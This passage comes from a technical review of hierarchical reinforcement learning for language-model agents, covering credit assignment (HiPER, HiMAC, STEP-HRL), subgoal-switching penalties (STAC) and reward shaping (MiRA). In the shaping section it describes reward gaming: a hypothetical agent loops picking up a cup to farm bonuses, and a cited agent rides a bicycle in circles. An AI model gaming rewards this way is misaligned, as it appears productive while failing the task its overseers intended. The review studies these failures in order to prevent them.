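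$$\delta_k^{\text{high}} = \underbrace{V^{\text{low}}(s_{b_k}, o_k) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k})}_{\text{choice of subgoal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=b_k}^{b_{k+1}-1} \delta_t^{\text{low}}}_{\text{execution}}$$

Even with $\lambda = 0$, HiPER's credit for a subgoal includes the agent's luck and skill in carrying it out. Here, a sound choice gets a negative score because of a mistake on turn 7. If the critic is accurate, the errors that execution adds to the credit average out to zero over many episodes, leaving only the value of the choice. HiPER could avoid this noise by using that first difference directly, but it would then rely entirely on the critic's estimate of each subgoal's value.

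### Credit for switching

The decision to keep or switch has an advantage of its own, based on the difference between the two kinds of value:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the probability that the agent switches subgoals. Suppose the agent is holding the cup on turn 5, but its subgoal is still "find the cup". Choosing a new subgoal is worth 0.6, keeping the old one is worth 0.3, and $\beta_t$ is 0.2. Switching then has an advantage of 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.24, and keeping the subgoal has an advantage of −0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.06. The less likely decision has the advantage of larger magnitude, so the two average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, as advantages should.

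The switching advantage depends entirely on the critic because its formula includes no reward from the episode, whereas the subgoal and action advantages contain at least some evidence of what happened next. One of its two values is also always for the option the agent did not take. HiPER trains $V^{\text{high}}$ only on turns where the agent switched, and $V^{\text{low}}$ only on the subgoal the agent was following. When the agent keeps "find the cup", the critic's estimate of what switching would have been worth has to come from other turns, where the agent did switch. Blame for keeping a subgoal too long is therefore the least reliable of the three signals, at least until the critic has been trained on many switches in similar situations.

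### From advantages to updates

HiPER standardizes each kind of advantage separately before the update by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*).

Standardizing can change which choices training discourages. In the successful cup episode with $\lambda = 0.95$, the three subgoals average about 0.47. If every episode in the batch looked the same, "clean the cup" would end up about 0.10 below average, and training would discourage it after all. A real batch mixes successes with failures, so the result depends on the other episodes. Standardizing also puts subgoals, actions and switches on the same scale, even if the critic's estimates hardly differ from one subgoal to another.

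### What the theorems assume

Peng and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, if $\lambda$ is 1 at both levels and the critic's values are exact. The experiments met neither condition, since $\lambda$ was 0.95 and the critic was still being trained. The proof is also limited to the plain policy gradient, without the standardization or PPO's limits on each update. It doesn't show how close the estimates in the experiments were to the true gradient.

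Under the same two assumptions, a second theorem shows that HiPER's action advantages vary no more than those of a flat estimator applied to the same agent, and vary less when the subgoals and boundaries carry information about the return. The flat estimator uses whole-episode returns and a critic that can't see the subgoal. The theorem doesn't cover the subgoal or switching advantages.

Part of the reduction comes from conditioning the critic on the subgoal. $V^{\text{low}}$ drops as soon as the agent writes a bad subgoal, such as putting away a dirty cup. Walking competently to the cabinet then gets an advantage near zero instead of being penalized for the bad subgoal.

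The rest comes from stopping at the boundary, and it can be large. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time after finding the cup and 10 per cent of the time after moving on without it. Starting with the right countertop raises the chance of finding the cup from 80 to 90 per cent, and so the chance of overall success from 50 to 55 per cent. Detecting that difference from final outcomes takes about 800 episodes of each kind, as calculated earlier. It takes about 100 if each search is instead scored 0.6 when it finds the cup and 0.1 when it doesn't.

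This reduction in variance depends on the critic already having accurate values for those two figures. A flat method with an equally good critic could also reduce its variance by setting $\lambda$ below 1, but the theorem does not compare HiPER with that method.

### A flat rival

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, the strongest flat method in HiPER's tests. GiGPO is designed to give each action its own credit without a critic or subgoals. It first compares several runs at the same task, as GRPO does. It then finds states that recur in those runs and compares the returns that followed different actions in the same state.

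Suppose four attempts at the cup task pass through the same state, with the agent at the second countertop and its hands empty. Two go on to the third countertop and succeed, and two go to the fridge and fail. The average return from that state is 0.5, so going to the third countertop scores 0.5 above it and going to the fridge 0.5 below, before any rescaling. GiGPO combines each action's score with the score for the whole run. The comparison needs no extra attempts and takes almost no time, but it depends on states repeating exactly. When a state occurs only once, there is nothing to compare, and the method adds nothing to GRPO. ALFWorld suits the method well because agents often revisit the same places.

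*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses no critic. Once a run is known to have succeeded, it estimates how necessary each action was and gives less credit to those that seem irrelevant.

### Results

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has up to 15 turns to find and buy a product that matches a request. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

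| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 56.8 | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 71.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER also learned faster. The 7B model passed 80 per cent on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. On tasks with two objects to find and put away, it scored 95.5 per cent against GiGPO's 79.2. One would expect a large lead on these tasks if separate credit helps most in tasks with several stages.

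Some of the comparisons are less reliable. The GiGPO scores in the table come from Feng and colleagues' own experiments, not from new runs alongside HiPER. With the smaller model on WebShop, HiPER led by 4 points, but its runs had a standard deviation of 9 points, so the lead could be chance.

It is also surprising that subgoals help in WebShop. In the one shopping run that Peng and colleagues print, the agent uses two subgoals, and both repeat nearly the whole request. The second only moves the shirt's color to the front. They acknowledge that planning is less pronounced in these short episodes, so it is unclear how much of the 8-point lead with the larger model comes from distinguishing good subgoals from bad ones.

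HiPER also tests the flat methods with its three-field prompt, to separate the effect of the output format from that of the new advantages. This table shows the results for the 1.5B model on ALFWorld.

| Training method | ReAct prompt | HiPER's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3 |

The prompt hurt the untrained model, which may not have followed the format reliably, but it raised PPO's final score by 13 points without changing how PPO assigns credit. HiPER scored another 14 points above that. Peng and colleagues also added a small penalty for keeping a subgoal, but only to HiPER, so the 14-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the new advantage estimates.

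GiGPO's improvement suggests that subgoals and state-by-state comparisons can work together. *HIPIF* (2026), a later method that also trains agents to write subgoals, supports this. Combining HIPIF with GiGPO worked better than either method alone on three benchmarks with a 3B model.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues later ran the released version of HiPER and built their own method on it. The table gives the best success rate each method reached during training, averaged over three runs.

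| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | HiPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, ALFWorld | 37.5 | 59.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, WebShop | 44.7 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ALFWorld | 7.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WebShop | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

HiPER therefore also outperforms flat training when other researchers run it and on another model family, although no method in the last row really learned the task. It kept this advantage even though many of its segments were only one turn long, which leaves little execution to separate from the subgoal.

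### Comparing whole plans

HiPER's separate credit depends heavily on its critic. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, get by without one. Their agent writes its whole plan before it acts, so they can hold the plan or the execution fixed while they vary the other. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The model writes several plans for the same task. The executor tries each plan once, always choosing its most likely output, and the plan's score is the return from that attempt. Training compares the scores and changes only the probabilities of the plan's tokens.
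2. The method takes the plan with the highest score, and the executor makes several attempts at it, this time with some randomness. Training compares these attempts and changes only the probabilities of the action tokens.

Suppose that six of eight plans for the cup task include cleaning the cup and succeed, while two omit that step and fail. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.75, so the six complete plans score 0.25 above average and the two incomplete ones 0.75 below. In the next phase, all eight attempts follow the same complete plan. If three of them fail, the plan can't be the reason they did worse than the other five.

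This separates planning from execution more directly than HiPER does, but also more coarsely. Every subgoal in a plan gets the same credit, so a useless fourth subgoal gets as much as the three good ones before it. Every action in an attempt also gets the same credit, as in GRPO. The executor marks the end of a subgoal with a special token, which gets the attempt's credit rather than a separate advantage.

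A plan's score still depends on what the executor can do. If the executor's most likely behavior at the sink is to turn the wrong tap, every plan that includes cleaning will fail. If all the plans fail, their scores are equal and the planner learns nothing from that task.

With the 7B Qwen2.5 model, HiMAC completed 92.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 84.1 per cent of WebShop tasks. It led GiGPO by 9 points on WebShop but by only about 1 point on ALFWorld, well within the variation between runs. HiMAC reached 75 per cent on ALFWorld after about 110 updates, compared with about 115 for GiGPO.

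When Jin and colleagues updated the planner and executor at the same time instead of in two phases, success fell to 85.3 per cent on ALFWorld and 74.8 per cent on WebShop. Training the executor on a random plan instead of the best one lowered success by only about 2.5 points on each benchmark. The larger drop from simultaneous updates fits their explanation that each level learns better when the other isn't changing.

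### Learning from recorded runs

STEP-HRL, introduced in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), keeps GLIDER's two rewards. The planner receives the environment's reward from the segment, and the executor receives 1 for completing the subgoal. STEP-HRL mainly changes the model's input. In a third role, the same model keeps a short written summary of progress within the current subgoal, which the executor reads instead of the full history. The planner reads the list of completed subgoals and the last summary.

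The summary matters for credit because a critic can give two situations different values only if the text it reads distinguishes them. An empty-handed agent at the second countertop is better off if it has already ruled out the first. If the text doesn't mention this, the critic assigns the same value whether or not the agent has checked the first countertop, and checking it seems to have achieved nothing. Zhen and colleagues found that performance dropped when they removed the summaries.

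STEP-HRL has a separate critic for each of the three roles. Like GLIDER, it learns by imitating recorded choices, with more weight on those that have higher advantages:

$$\text{weight} = \exp(A/\eta)$$

In their tests, $\eta = 0.95$ worked best. With that value, a choice with an advantage of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.52, and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.81. The agent still learns to imitate the worse choice, but less strongly, whereas a policy gradient would push it away from that choice.

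The executor also signals when a subgoal is finished by adding a marker to its action. Zhen and colleagues warn that it may do this too early or too late, which distorts the critic's estimates. If the executor marks "clean the cup" as finished while the cup is still dirty, the planner's critic attributes the resulting failure to the subgoal rather than to the executor's early stop.

| | HiPER | HiMAC | STEP-HRL |
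|---|---|---|---|
| What gets planning credit | Each subgoal | The whole plan | Each subgoal |
| Evidence for that credit | Rewards and later boundary values | One attempt per plan, compared with other plans | Rewards during the segment and the value of what follows |
| Evidence for action credit | Progress up to the next boundary | Other attempts at the same plan | Completing the subgoal |
| Separate credit for switching | Yes | No | No |
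| Source of the baseline | One critic with two heads | Group averages | Three critics |
| Training data | New attempts | New attempts | Expert demonstrations and recorded attempts |

The published scores are not enough to determine which kind of credit works best. With Llama 3 8B, STEP-HRL completed 97.8 per cent of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75.4 per cent for GLIDER, and scored 77.8 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 68.3. But Zhen and colleagues report that imitation alone, before any reinforcement learning, beat the earlier methods, so much of the improvement must come from the summaries and the demonstrations, which a language model from DeepSeek had divided into subgoals beforehand.

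HiPER and HiMAC are easier to compare, because they used the same base models and neither relied on demonstrations. With the 1.5B model, HiPER scored 95.3 per cent on ALFWorld to HiMAC's 89.9, but HiMAC scored 83.4 per cent on WebShop to HiPER's 71.4. HiMAC seems to have trained for longer, though, since even its 7B version needed about 220 updates to reach 65 per cent on WebShop, while HiPER's training stopped at 150.

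## When to keep a subgoal and when to replace it

A HiPER agent can switch subgoals too early or too late. If it drops "find the cup" after one look at the first countertop, it never commits to a search. If it keeps that subgoal while holding the cup, it delays going to the sink.

If an agent replaces its subgoal every turn, the subgoal only labels that turn and the policy is still flat. This also makes HiPER's credit assignment for actions worse, because an action in a one-turn segment gets only the one-step estimate, which relies most heavily on the critic. But an agent that keeps one subgoal for the whole episode plans only once, so it can't change course when it finds something unexpected.

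### Why learned options disappear

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) presented a method that learns the policies and termination conditions of options together, using only the task's reward. The designer chooses the number of options but specifies no subgoals. In the four-room grid, the learned options tended to end near doorways, where a person might have put the boundaries, but in Atari games the options tended to get shorter as training went on.

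The rule for learning when to stop explains why. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing with option $o$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing afresh. The advantage of continuing is

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

The advantage of continuing an option is the value of continuing it minus the value of choosing again. Training makes termination less likely where this advantage is positive and more likely where it is negative. If the planner always picks the best option, the advantage is never positive, because choosing again lets it pick the current option or a better one.

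Suppose the agent is at the sink and continuing with "clean the cup" is worth 0.700. If the critic's estimate for another option is slightly too high, at 0.705, the advantage is −0.005, and training makes the agent more likely to stop cleaning. If the estimate is too low, the planner would choose "clean the cup" again, and the advantage is zero. Small errors in the estimate for the other option can therefore only make termination more likely.

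A planner that can reconsider without penalty has no reason to commit to a subgoal. The return doesn't necessarily fall as options get shorter either, because primitive actions can always express the best policy. Bacon and colleagues counteracted this shortening by adding 0.01 to the advantage of continuing an option. In the example, this changes the advantage from −0.005 to +0.005, so the agent becomes more likely to finish cleaning.

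Options can also collapse in the other direction. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) describes two trivial outcomes of learning options from the task reward, in which either the planner changes options at every step or one option solves the whole task. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) attributes the collapse to training on a single task, which an agent can solve without options. Its method instead trains a small set of options on several tasks. A language-model agent can also reach the second outcome by writing a subgoal that restates the whole task. HiPER's prompt forbids this, but the agent came close to doing it in the printed shopping run.

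### A cost for reconsidering

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argued that options are useful because they save computation. Choosing an option takes deliberation, while following one takes little computation. They therefore penalized the agent by a deliberation cost, $\eta$, each time it switches options. If an option lasts $d$ steps on average, the penalty per step is $\eta/d$, which falls as options get longer. With $\eta = 0.02$ and no discounting, an agent that chooses again on each of the cup task's twelve turns incurs a total penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.06 for an agent that makes three choices.

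In the learning rule, the cost becomes a margin like the one Bacon and colleagues had added by hand. Training favors continuing whenever

$$A(s,o) + \eta > 0$$

so a new option has to be better than the current one by more than $\eta$ to justify a switch.

Without the cost, the probability of termination quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. Adding the cost made options last longer. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, these longer options ended mainly at intersections, where the agent has a real choice of direction. The table gives final game scores when the cost affects only the immediate decision to stop.

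| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost helped in all four games, and 0.02 was best in each. The scores have no error margins. Results were more erratic when Harb and colleagues also counted the cost of future switches. They also note that a given cost has less effect in games with larger rewards, so a designer has to adjust it to the task.

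Deliberation uses a language-model agent's tokens and time. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, add a third drawback, instability, because an agent that keeps replanning may backtrack or swing between subgoals. They weigh these drawbacks against the expected gain from replacing the current plan. That gain tends to grow as the plan goes out of date, and after surprising observations.

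They tested this by prompting Llama 3.3 70B, without further training, to plan at different fixed intervals. The tasks were Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, and a search through a partly hidden graph. In both, an intermediate frequency worked better than planning on every turn or never planning. The environments waited while the model planned, so delay can't explain why constant planning did worse. The web agents in *Plan-and-Act* did better when they replanned after every action than when they kept a fixed plan, but that comparison doesn't show whether replanning less often would have worked better still.

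### Penalizing both kinds of mistake

A deliberation cost discourages switching but does nothing about subgoals that last too long. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added STAC ("stable temporal abstraction via constrained optimization") to HiPER's training, which penalizes both switching too often and keeping a subgoal too long.

STAC counts how many turns the current subgoal has lasted, including the turn on which the agent wrote it. It then applies two costs:

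- The premature cost is 1 if the agent switches when the subgoal has lasted fewer than two turns, and 0 otherwise.
- The stale cost is 1 if the agent keeps a subgoal that has already lasted eight turns or more, and 0 otherwise.

Each cost has a weight of 0.1. If $\bar A_t^{\text{switch}}$ is HiPER's advantage for the decision to keep or switch, after standardization, the new advantage is

$$\bar A_t^{\text{switch}} - 0.1\,c_t^{\text{premature}} - 0.1\,c_t^{\text{stale}}$$

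At most one penalty applies on any turn. Suppose the agent wrote "find the cup" on turn 1 and switches on turn 2. If the standardized advantage of switching was 0.05, it becomes −0.05, and training discourages the switch. If the cup was already visible and the advantage was 0.60, it becomes 0.50, and training still encourages the switch. The penalty therefore mostly matters when the advantage is near zero. Because advantages are standardized, the weight amounts to about a tenth of a standard deviation in every task, which avoids the scaling problem that Harb and colleagues describe.

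The lower threshold of two turns is the smallest that discourages one-turn subgoals. To set the upper threshold, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues counted the subgoals in solved ALFWorld episodes, which averaged 5.61 per episode. Dividing the 50-turn limit by this number gives 8.9, which they rounded down to 8. They fixed both thresholds in advance.

STAC penalizes only the keep-or-switch decision because a penalty in the reward would also change the credit for other choices. Suppose the agent finds the cup efficiently, writes the subgoal "clean the cup" and replaces it one turn later. A penalty in the reward would lower the return that followed the search, so "find the cup" could lose credit for a later mistake. The critic's value estimates would also come to include the penalty. STAC adds its penalties after HiPER has computed all its advantages, so they don't change the credit for subgoals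 and actions or the critic's training targets.

### What STAC changed

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. "Best" is the highest score each run reached during training.

| Model and benchmark | HiPER, best | STAC, best | HiPER, final | STAC, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, WebShop | 61.4 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 67.5 |
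| Llama 3.2 1B, ALFWorld | 28.6 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WebShop | 1.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 15.3 |

STAC scored higher in all eight comparisons, and seven of the differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. With three runs each, the size of the gain is very uncertain. For the best ALFWorld scores with Qwen3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from almost zero to 16 points.

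STAC made HiPER's agent keep its subgoals longer. With Qwen3 on ALFWorld, the agent replaced a one-turn-old subgoal on 55.3 per cent of turns without STAC and 7.3 per cent with it, and the average segment grew from 1.70 to 4.02 turns. On WebShop, premature replanning fell from 59.7 to 15.1 per cent of turns, and segments averaged 2.91 turns with STAC. At the end of training with STAC, 27 per cent of ALFWorld segments still lasted a single turn.

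These figures count every decision to switch subgoals, even when the new subgoal only rewords the old one. An agent that goes from "find the cup" to "look for the cup" is counted as switching, though it is still pursuing the same objective. HiPER's agents may therefore have changed objectives less often than they switched subgoals.

Almost all of the ALFWorld gain with Qwen3 came from tasks with two objects to find and put away. Success on these rose from 23.1 to 81.1 per cent, while the other five categories changed by about 3 points or less. Two-object tasks should benefit most from well-timed switches, because the agent must finish with one object before starting on the next. But HiPER's score on them had a standard deviation of 31 points between runs. In one HiPER run, the model eventually followed the output format on only 1.6 per cent of turns, so the program could seldom read a keep-or-switch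 decision. That agent still completed 81 per cent of its test episodes. Every STAC run followed the format on at least 99.6 per cent of turns, which may explain some of STAC's advantage.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalties, using Qwen3 on ALFWorld. All results are percentages, and the last two columns are percentages of turns.

| Weight | Best success | Premature replanning | Keeping a stale subgoal |
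|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3 | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| 0.025 | 87.2 | 31.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 91.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 90.9 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.4 | 87.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

Success peaks at a penalty weight of 0.1, although the scores from 0.05 to 0.2 are too close to separate. Above 0.1, both kinds of violation keep falling, but success declines. Some of the switches and long segments that STAC penalizes must therefore be useful, and eliminating them would be a mistake. The researchers chose 0.1 from this sweep, which somewhat favors STAC in the ALFWorld result with Qwen3. They reused the weight for WebShop and Llama, so those gains are better evidence that it carries over.

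Applying one penalty at a time shows which mistake matters more. Again, the results are for Qwen3 on ALFWorld.

| Penalty | Best success | Premature replanning | Keeping a stale subgoal | Average segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.70 turns |
| Premature only | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.70 turns |
| Stale only | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.60 turns |
| Both | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.02 turns |

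Each penalty reduces its own kind of mistake and has little effect on the other kind. The premature penalty accounts for most of the gain in success. The stale penalty makes the agent less likely to keep a subgoal that is no longer useful, but it has no clear benefit for success. Adding it to the premature penalty raises success by 2.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

### A conflict with HiPER's own results

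Peng and colleagues found that in their ALFWorld runs, the HiPER agent switched subgoals more and more often early in training, then settled into keeping them for several turns. They conclude that it did not collapse into switching every turn or never switching.

HiPER also applies a small penalty for keeping a subgoal, roughly the opposite of a deliberation cost, to prevent the agent from never switching. With the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, success was 76.6 per cent without this penalty and 95.3 per cent with a penalty of 0.3. Every value tested from 0.1 to 0.5 gave more than 90 per cent. In a well-behaved run the agent keeps its subgoal on most turns, so the penalty may also have helped by penalising long episodes more.

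Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set the keep penalty to zero for both HiPER and STAC in the Qwen3 and Llama runs. This treats the two methods equally, but HiPER might have scored higher if its penalty had been tuned. The zero penalty is unlikely to explain the frequent switching, because removing a penalty for keeping a subgoal should make an agent keep it more often.

Model size is a more plausible explanation. Peng and colleagues trained agents with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while the main STAC runs used models with 0.6 and 1 billion. The critic's size may matter in particular, because HiPER relies entirely on the critic to assign credit for switching. When Peng and colleagues paired their 1.5B agent with a 0.5B critic, success on two-object tasks dropped from 91.3 to 39.3 per cent. HiPER also did badly on these tasks in the STAC experiments, where the Qwen3 critic had 0.6 billion parameters.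 Nobody has tested whether a larger critic would remove the need for STAC.

STAC also helped in a separate ALFWorld comparison with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, but the gain was smaller, at 3.9 points for the best checkpoint and 4.7 at the end of training. HiPER's final score was 85.2 per cent, so STAC finished at about 90 per cent. Peng and colleagues report a higher score, 95.3 per cent, for HiPER with its keep penalty, but that is a best score rather than a final one. STAC's gain could shrink further with larger models, and there are no STAC results above 1.5 billion parameters.

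The best thresholds are also an open question, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues tried only two and eight. The right duration depends on the situation. The kitchen in one of Peng and colleagues' printed runs has 19 cabinets, so a sensible search for a cup could easily take more than eight turns. Two-object tasks average 8.44 subgoals, so allowing eight turns for each would exceed the 50-turn limit. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues suggest dividing the turns left by the number of subgoals left, but have not tested this. That rule would still depend only on time, while the agent needs to judge whether it has the cup and, if not, whether it is still worth looking.

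## Rewarding progress through subgoals

HiPER infers the value of the subgoal "find the cup" from the final reward. The alternative is to check whether the agent completed the subgoal and, if so, give it a milestone reward immediately. The agent receives milestone rewards only during training. The checker can be a program, a language model or a person.

GLIDER and STEP-HRL give milestone rewards only to their executors. Many other methods add the milestone reward to the task reward and train the agent to maximize the sum. The policy with the highest total reward may not be the best at the task.

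### Bonuses that change the best policy

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 0.3 every time the agent picks up the cup, on top of the final reward of 1, with no discounting. An agent that finishes the task in twelve turns gets 1.3. Another agent picks up the cup on turn 4, puts it down on turn 5, picks it up again on turn 6, and so on until the 50-turn limit. It collects 24 bonuses, or 7.2 in total. If it repeated this only until turn 42 and completed the task in the last eight turns, it would get 7.0, so the best policy under these rewards never cleans the cup.

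In a 1998 experiment that Klassen (2016) cites in lecture slides on reward shaping, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

Rewarding each subgoal only once per episode stops the loop, but the bonus can still favour a route that succeeds less often. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and passing a milestone adds 0.3. A route that succeeds 60 per cent of the time but skips the milestone averages 0.6, while one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and always passes the milestone averages 0.8.

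### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can express how far the task has progressed. Each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

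where $\gamma$ is the same discount as in the return. If picking up the cup raises the potential, putting it down lowers it again, and the agent has to pay back what it gained.

Adding up these payments over an episode of $T$ turns gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Each potential between the first and last states appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels out. If the potential is zero whenever the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

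In the cup task, let the potential be 0 at the start, 1/3 once the agent has the cup, 2/3 once the cup is clean and 0 when the episode ends. Without discounting, the rewards are:

| Event | Outcome reward | Change in potential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the cup | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| The agent cleans the cup | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 |
| The agent puts the cup away | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The total is still 1, but the agent now receives it in three parts. An agent that runs out of time with a clean cup in its hand loses the 2/3 it had received and finishes with a total of 0, as it would have without shaping.

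Shaping helps because the reward arrives earlier. With one-step updates, picking up the cup earns credit in the first episode, even if the agent drops the cup later. Klassen's slides show that, for any policy, shaping lowers the value of a state and of each action there by $\Phi(s)$. The true advantages therefore don't change, and a good potential gives the critic less to learn. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. GRPO, which compares whole-episode scores from the same starting point, would gain nothing from exact shaping, because every score would shift by the same amount.

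Ng and colleagues also applied the idea to subgoals. In one test, an agent must collect four flags in a grid in the right order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. They report that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time. They also prove that any added reward not based on a potential can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

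### How MiRA measures progress

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, apply a looser version of shaping to language-model agents. Their method, MiRA, from Google DeepMind, addresses agents' tendency to get stuck repeating themselves on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. This accounted for between 42 and 49 per cent of failures in several models they analyzed.

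MiRA works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and a screenshot of the first page, and writes a fixed number of subgoals, typically four. For a request to ask a sports forum about running shoes under $100, they are to open the forum, start a new post, write the question and submit it.
2. The agent attempts tasks. One language model judges whether each run succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks which subgoals the agent had completed at each turn.
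3. A program turns these checks into a progress label between 0 and 1 for every turn of the successful runs.
4. A progress critic learns to predict the labels from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. A separate outcome critic learns to predict final success.
5. The agent receives the final reward plus a fraction of each change in predicted progress.
6. The agent trains on these rewards, then moves on to new tasks similar to the ones it failed. There are six such phases.

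The labels rise in a straight line between one completed subgoal and the next. If the agent completes subgoal $j$ of $K$ at turn $t_j$ and the next one at turn $t_{j+1}$, the label for a turn $t$ in between is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right)$$

An earlier version of the paper from March 2026, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gives an example of a run that ends at turn 9, with three subgoals completed at turns 2, 4 and 6. Turn 3 gets a label of 0.5. The last stretch extends to turn 9 instead of turn 6 so that progress keeps rising while the agent checks its work and exits, which gives turn 7 a label of about 0.87.

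If $P(s)$ is the progress critic's prediction, the shaped reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. For each action, MiRA combines a one-step estimate with a whole-episode return, as intermediate rules do, and uses the outcome critic's values as the baseline.

After training, the agent runs without the subgoals, the checker or either critic. Like a flat agent, it chooses one action based on the task, its past actions and the page. MiRA therefore uses subgoals to shape the reward, but doesn't give the agent a planner or a rule for ending a segment.

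### How well the subgoals predict success

Wang and colleagues measured how well the share of completed subgoals distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, using runs by an agent trained with MiRA. They report an AUROC of 0.84, which means that if we pick one successful run and one failed run at random, the successful run will have completed a larger share of its subgoals about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

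Completing every subgoal was a less reliable sign that a run had succeeded. Its precision was 0.79, so 21 per cent of the runs that completed all their subgoals still failed the task. Its recall was 0.60, so 40 per cent of the successful runs had at least one subgoal that the checker did not mark as complete. The subgoals are therefore more useful for measuring progress than for judging whether a run succeeded.

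Precision and recall also depend on which model is doing the task. With the same subgoals and checker, precision was 0.74 and recall 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting tasks into six subgoals instead of three raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56. With more subgoals, a run that passes all of them is more likely to have succeeded, but a successful run is also more likely to miss one.

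### Results on websites

The cleanest comparison is with WebRL, the flat web agent that supplied the training runs for *Plan-and-Act*. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods, using the same starting model and number of training phases. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training method | WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.9 | 18.8 |
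| WebRL | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| MiRA | 43.0 | 30.4 |

MiRA's lead on WebArena-Lite was 13 tasks. It was largest on the software-development and shop-administration sites, where tasks often have to follow a set order, and there was no difference on the map site. When the researchers removed only the progress critic, success levelled off near 35 per cent, about the same as WebRL, which is good evidence that the milestone signal is responsible for the gain. Without the whole-episode returns, success fell to about 25 per cent early in training and recovered only to about 37 per cent, because the outcome critic's early errors went straight into the updates.

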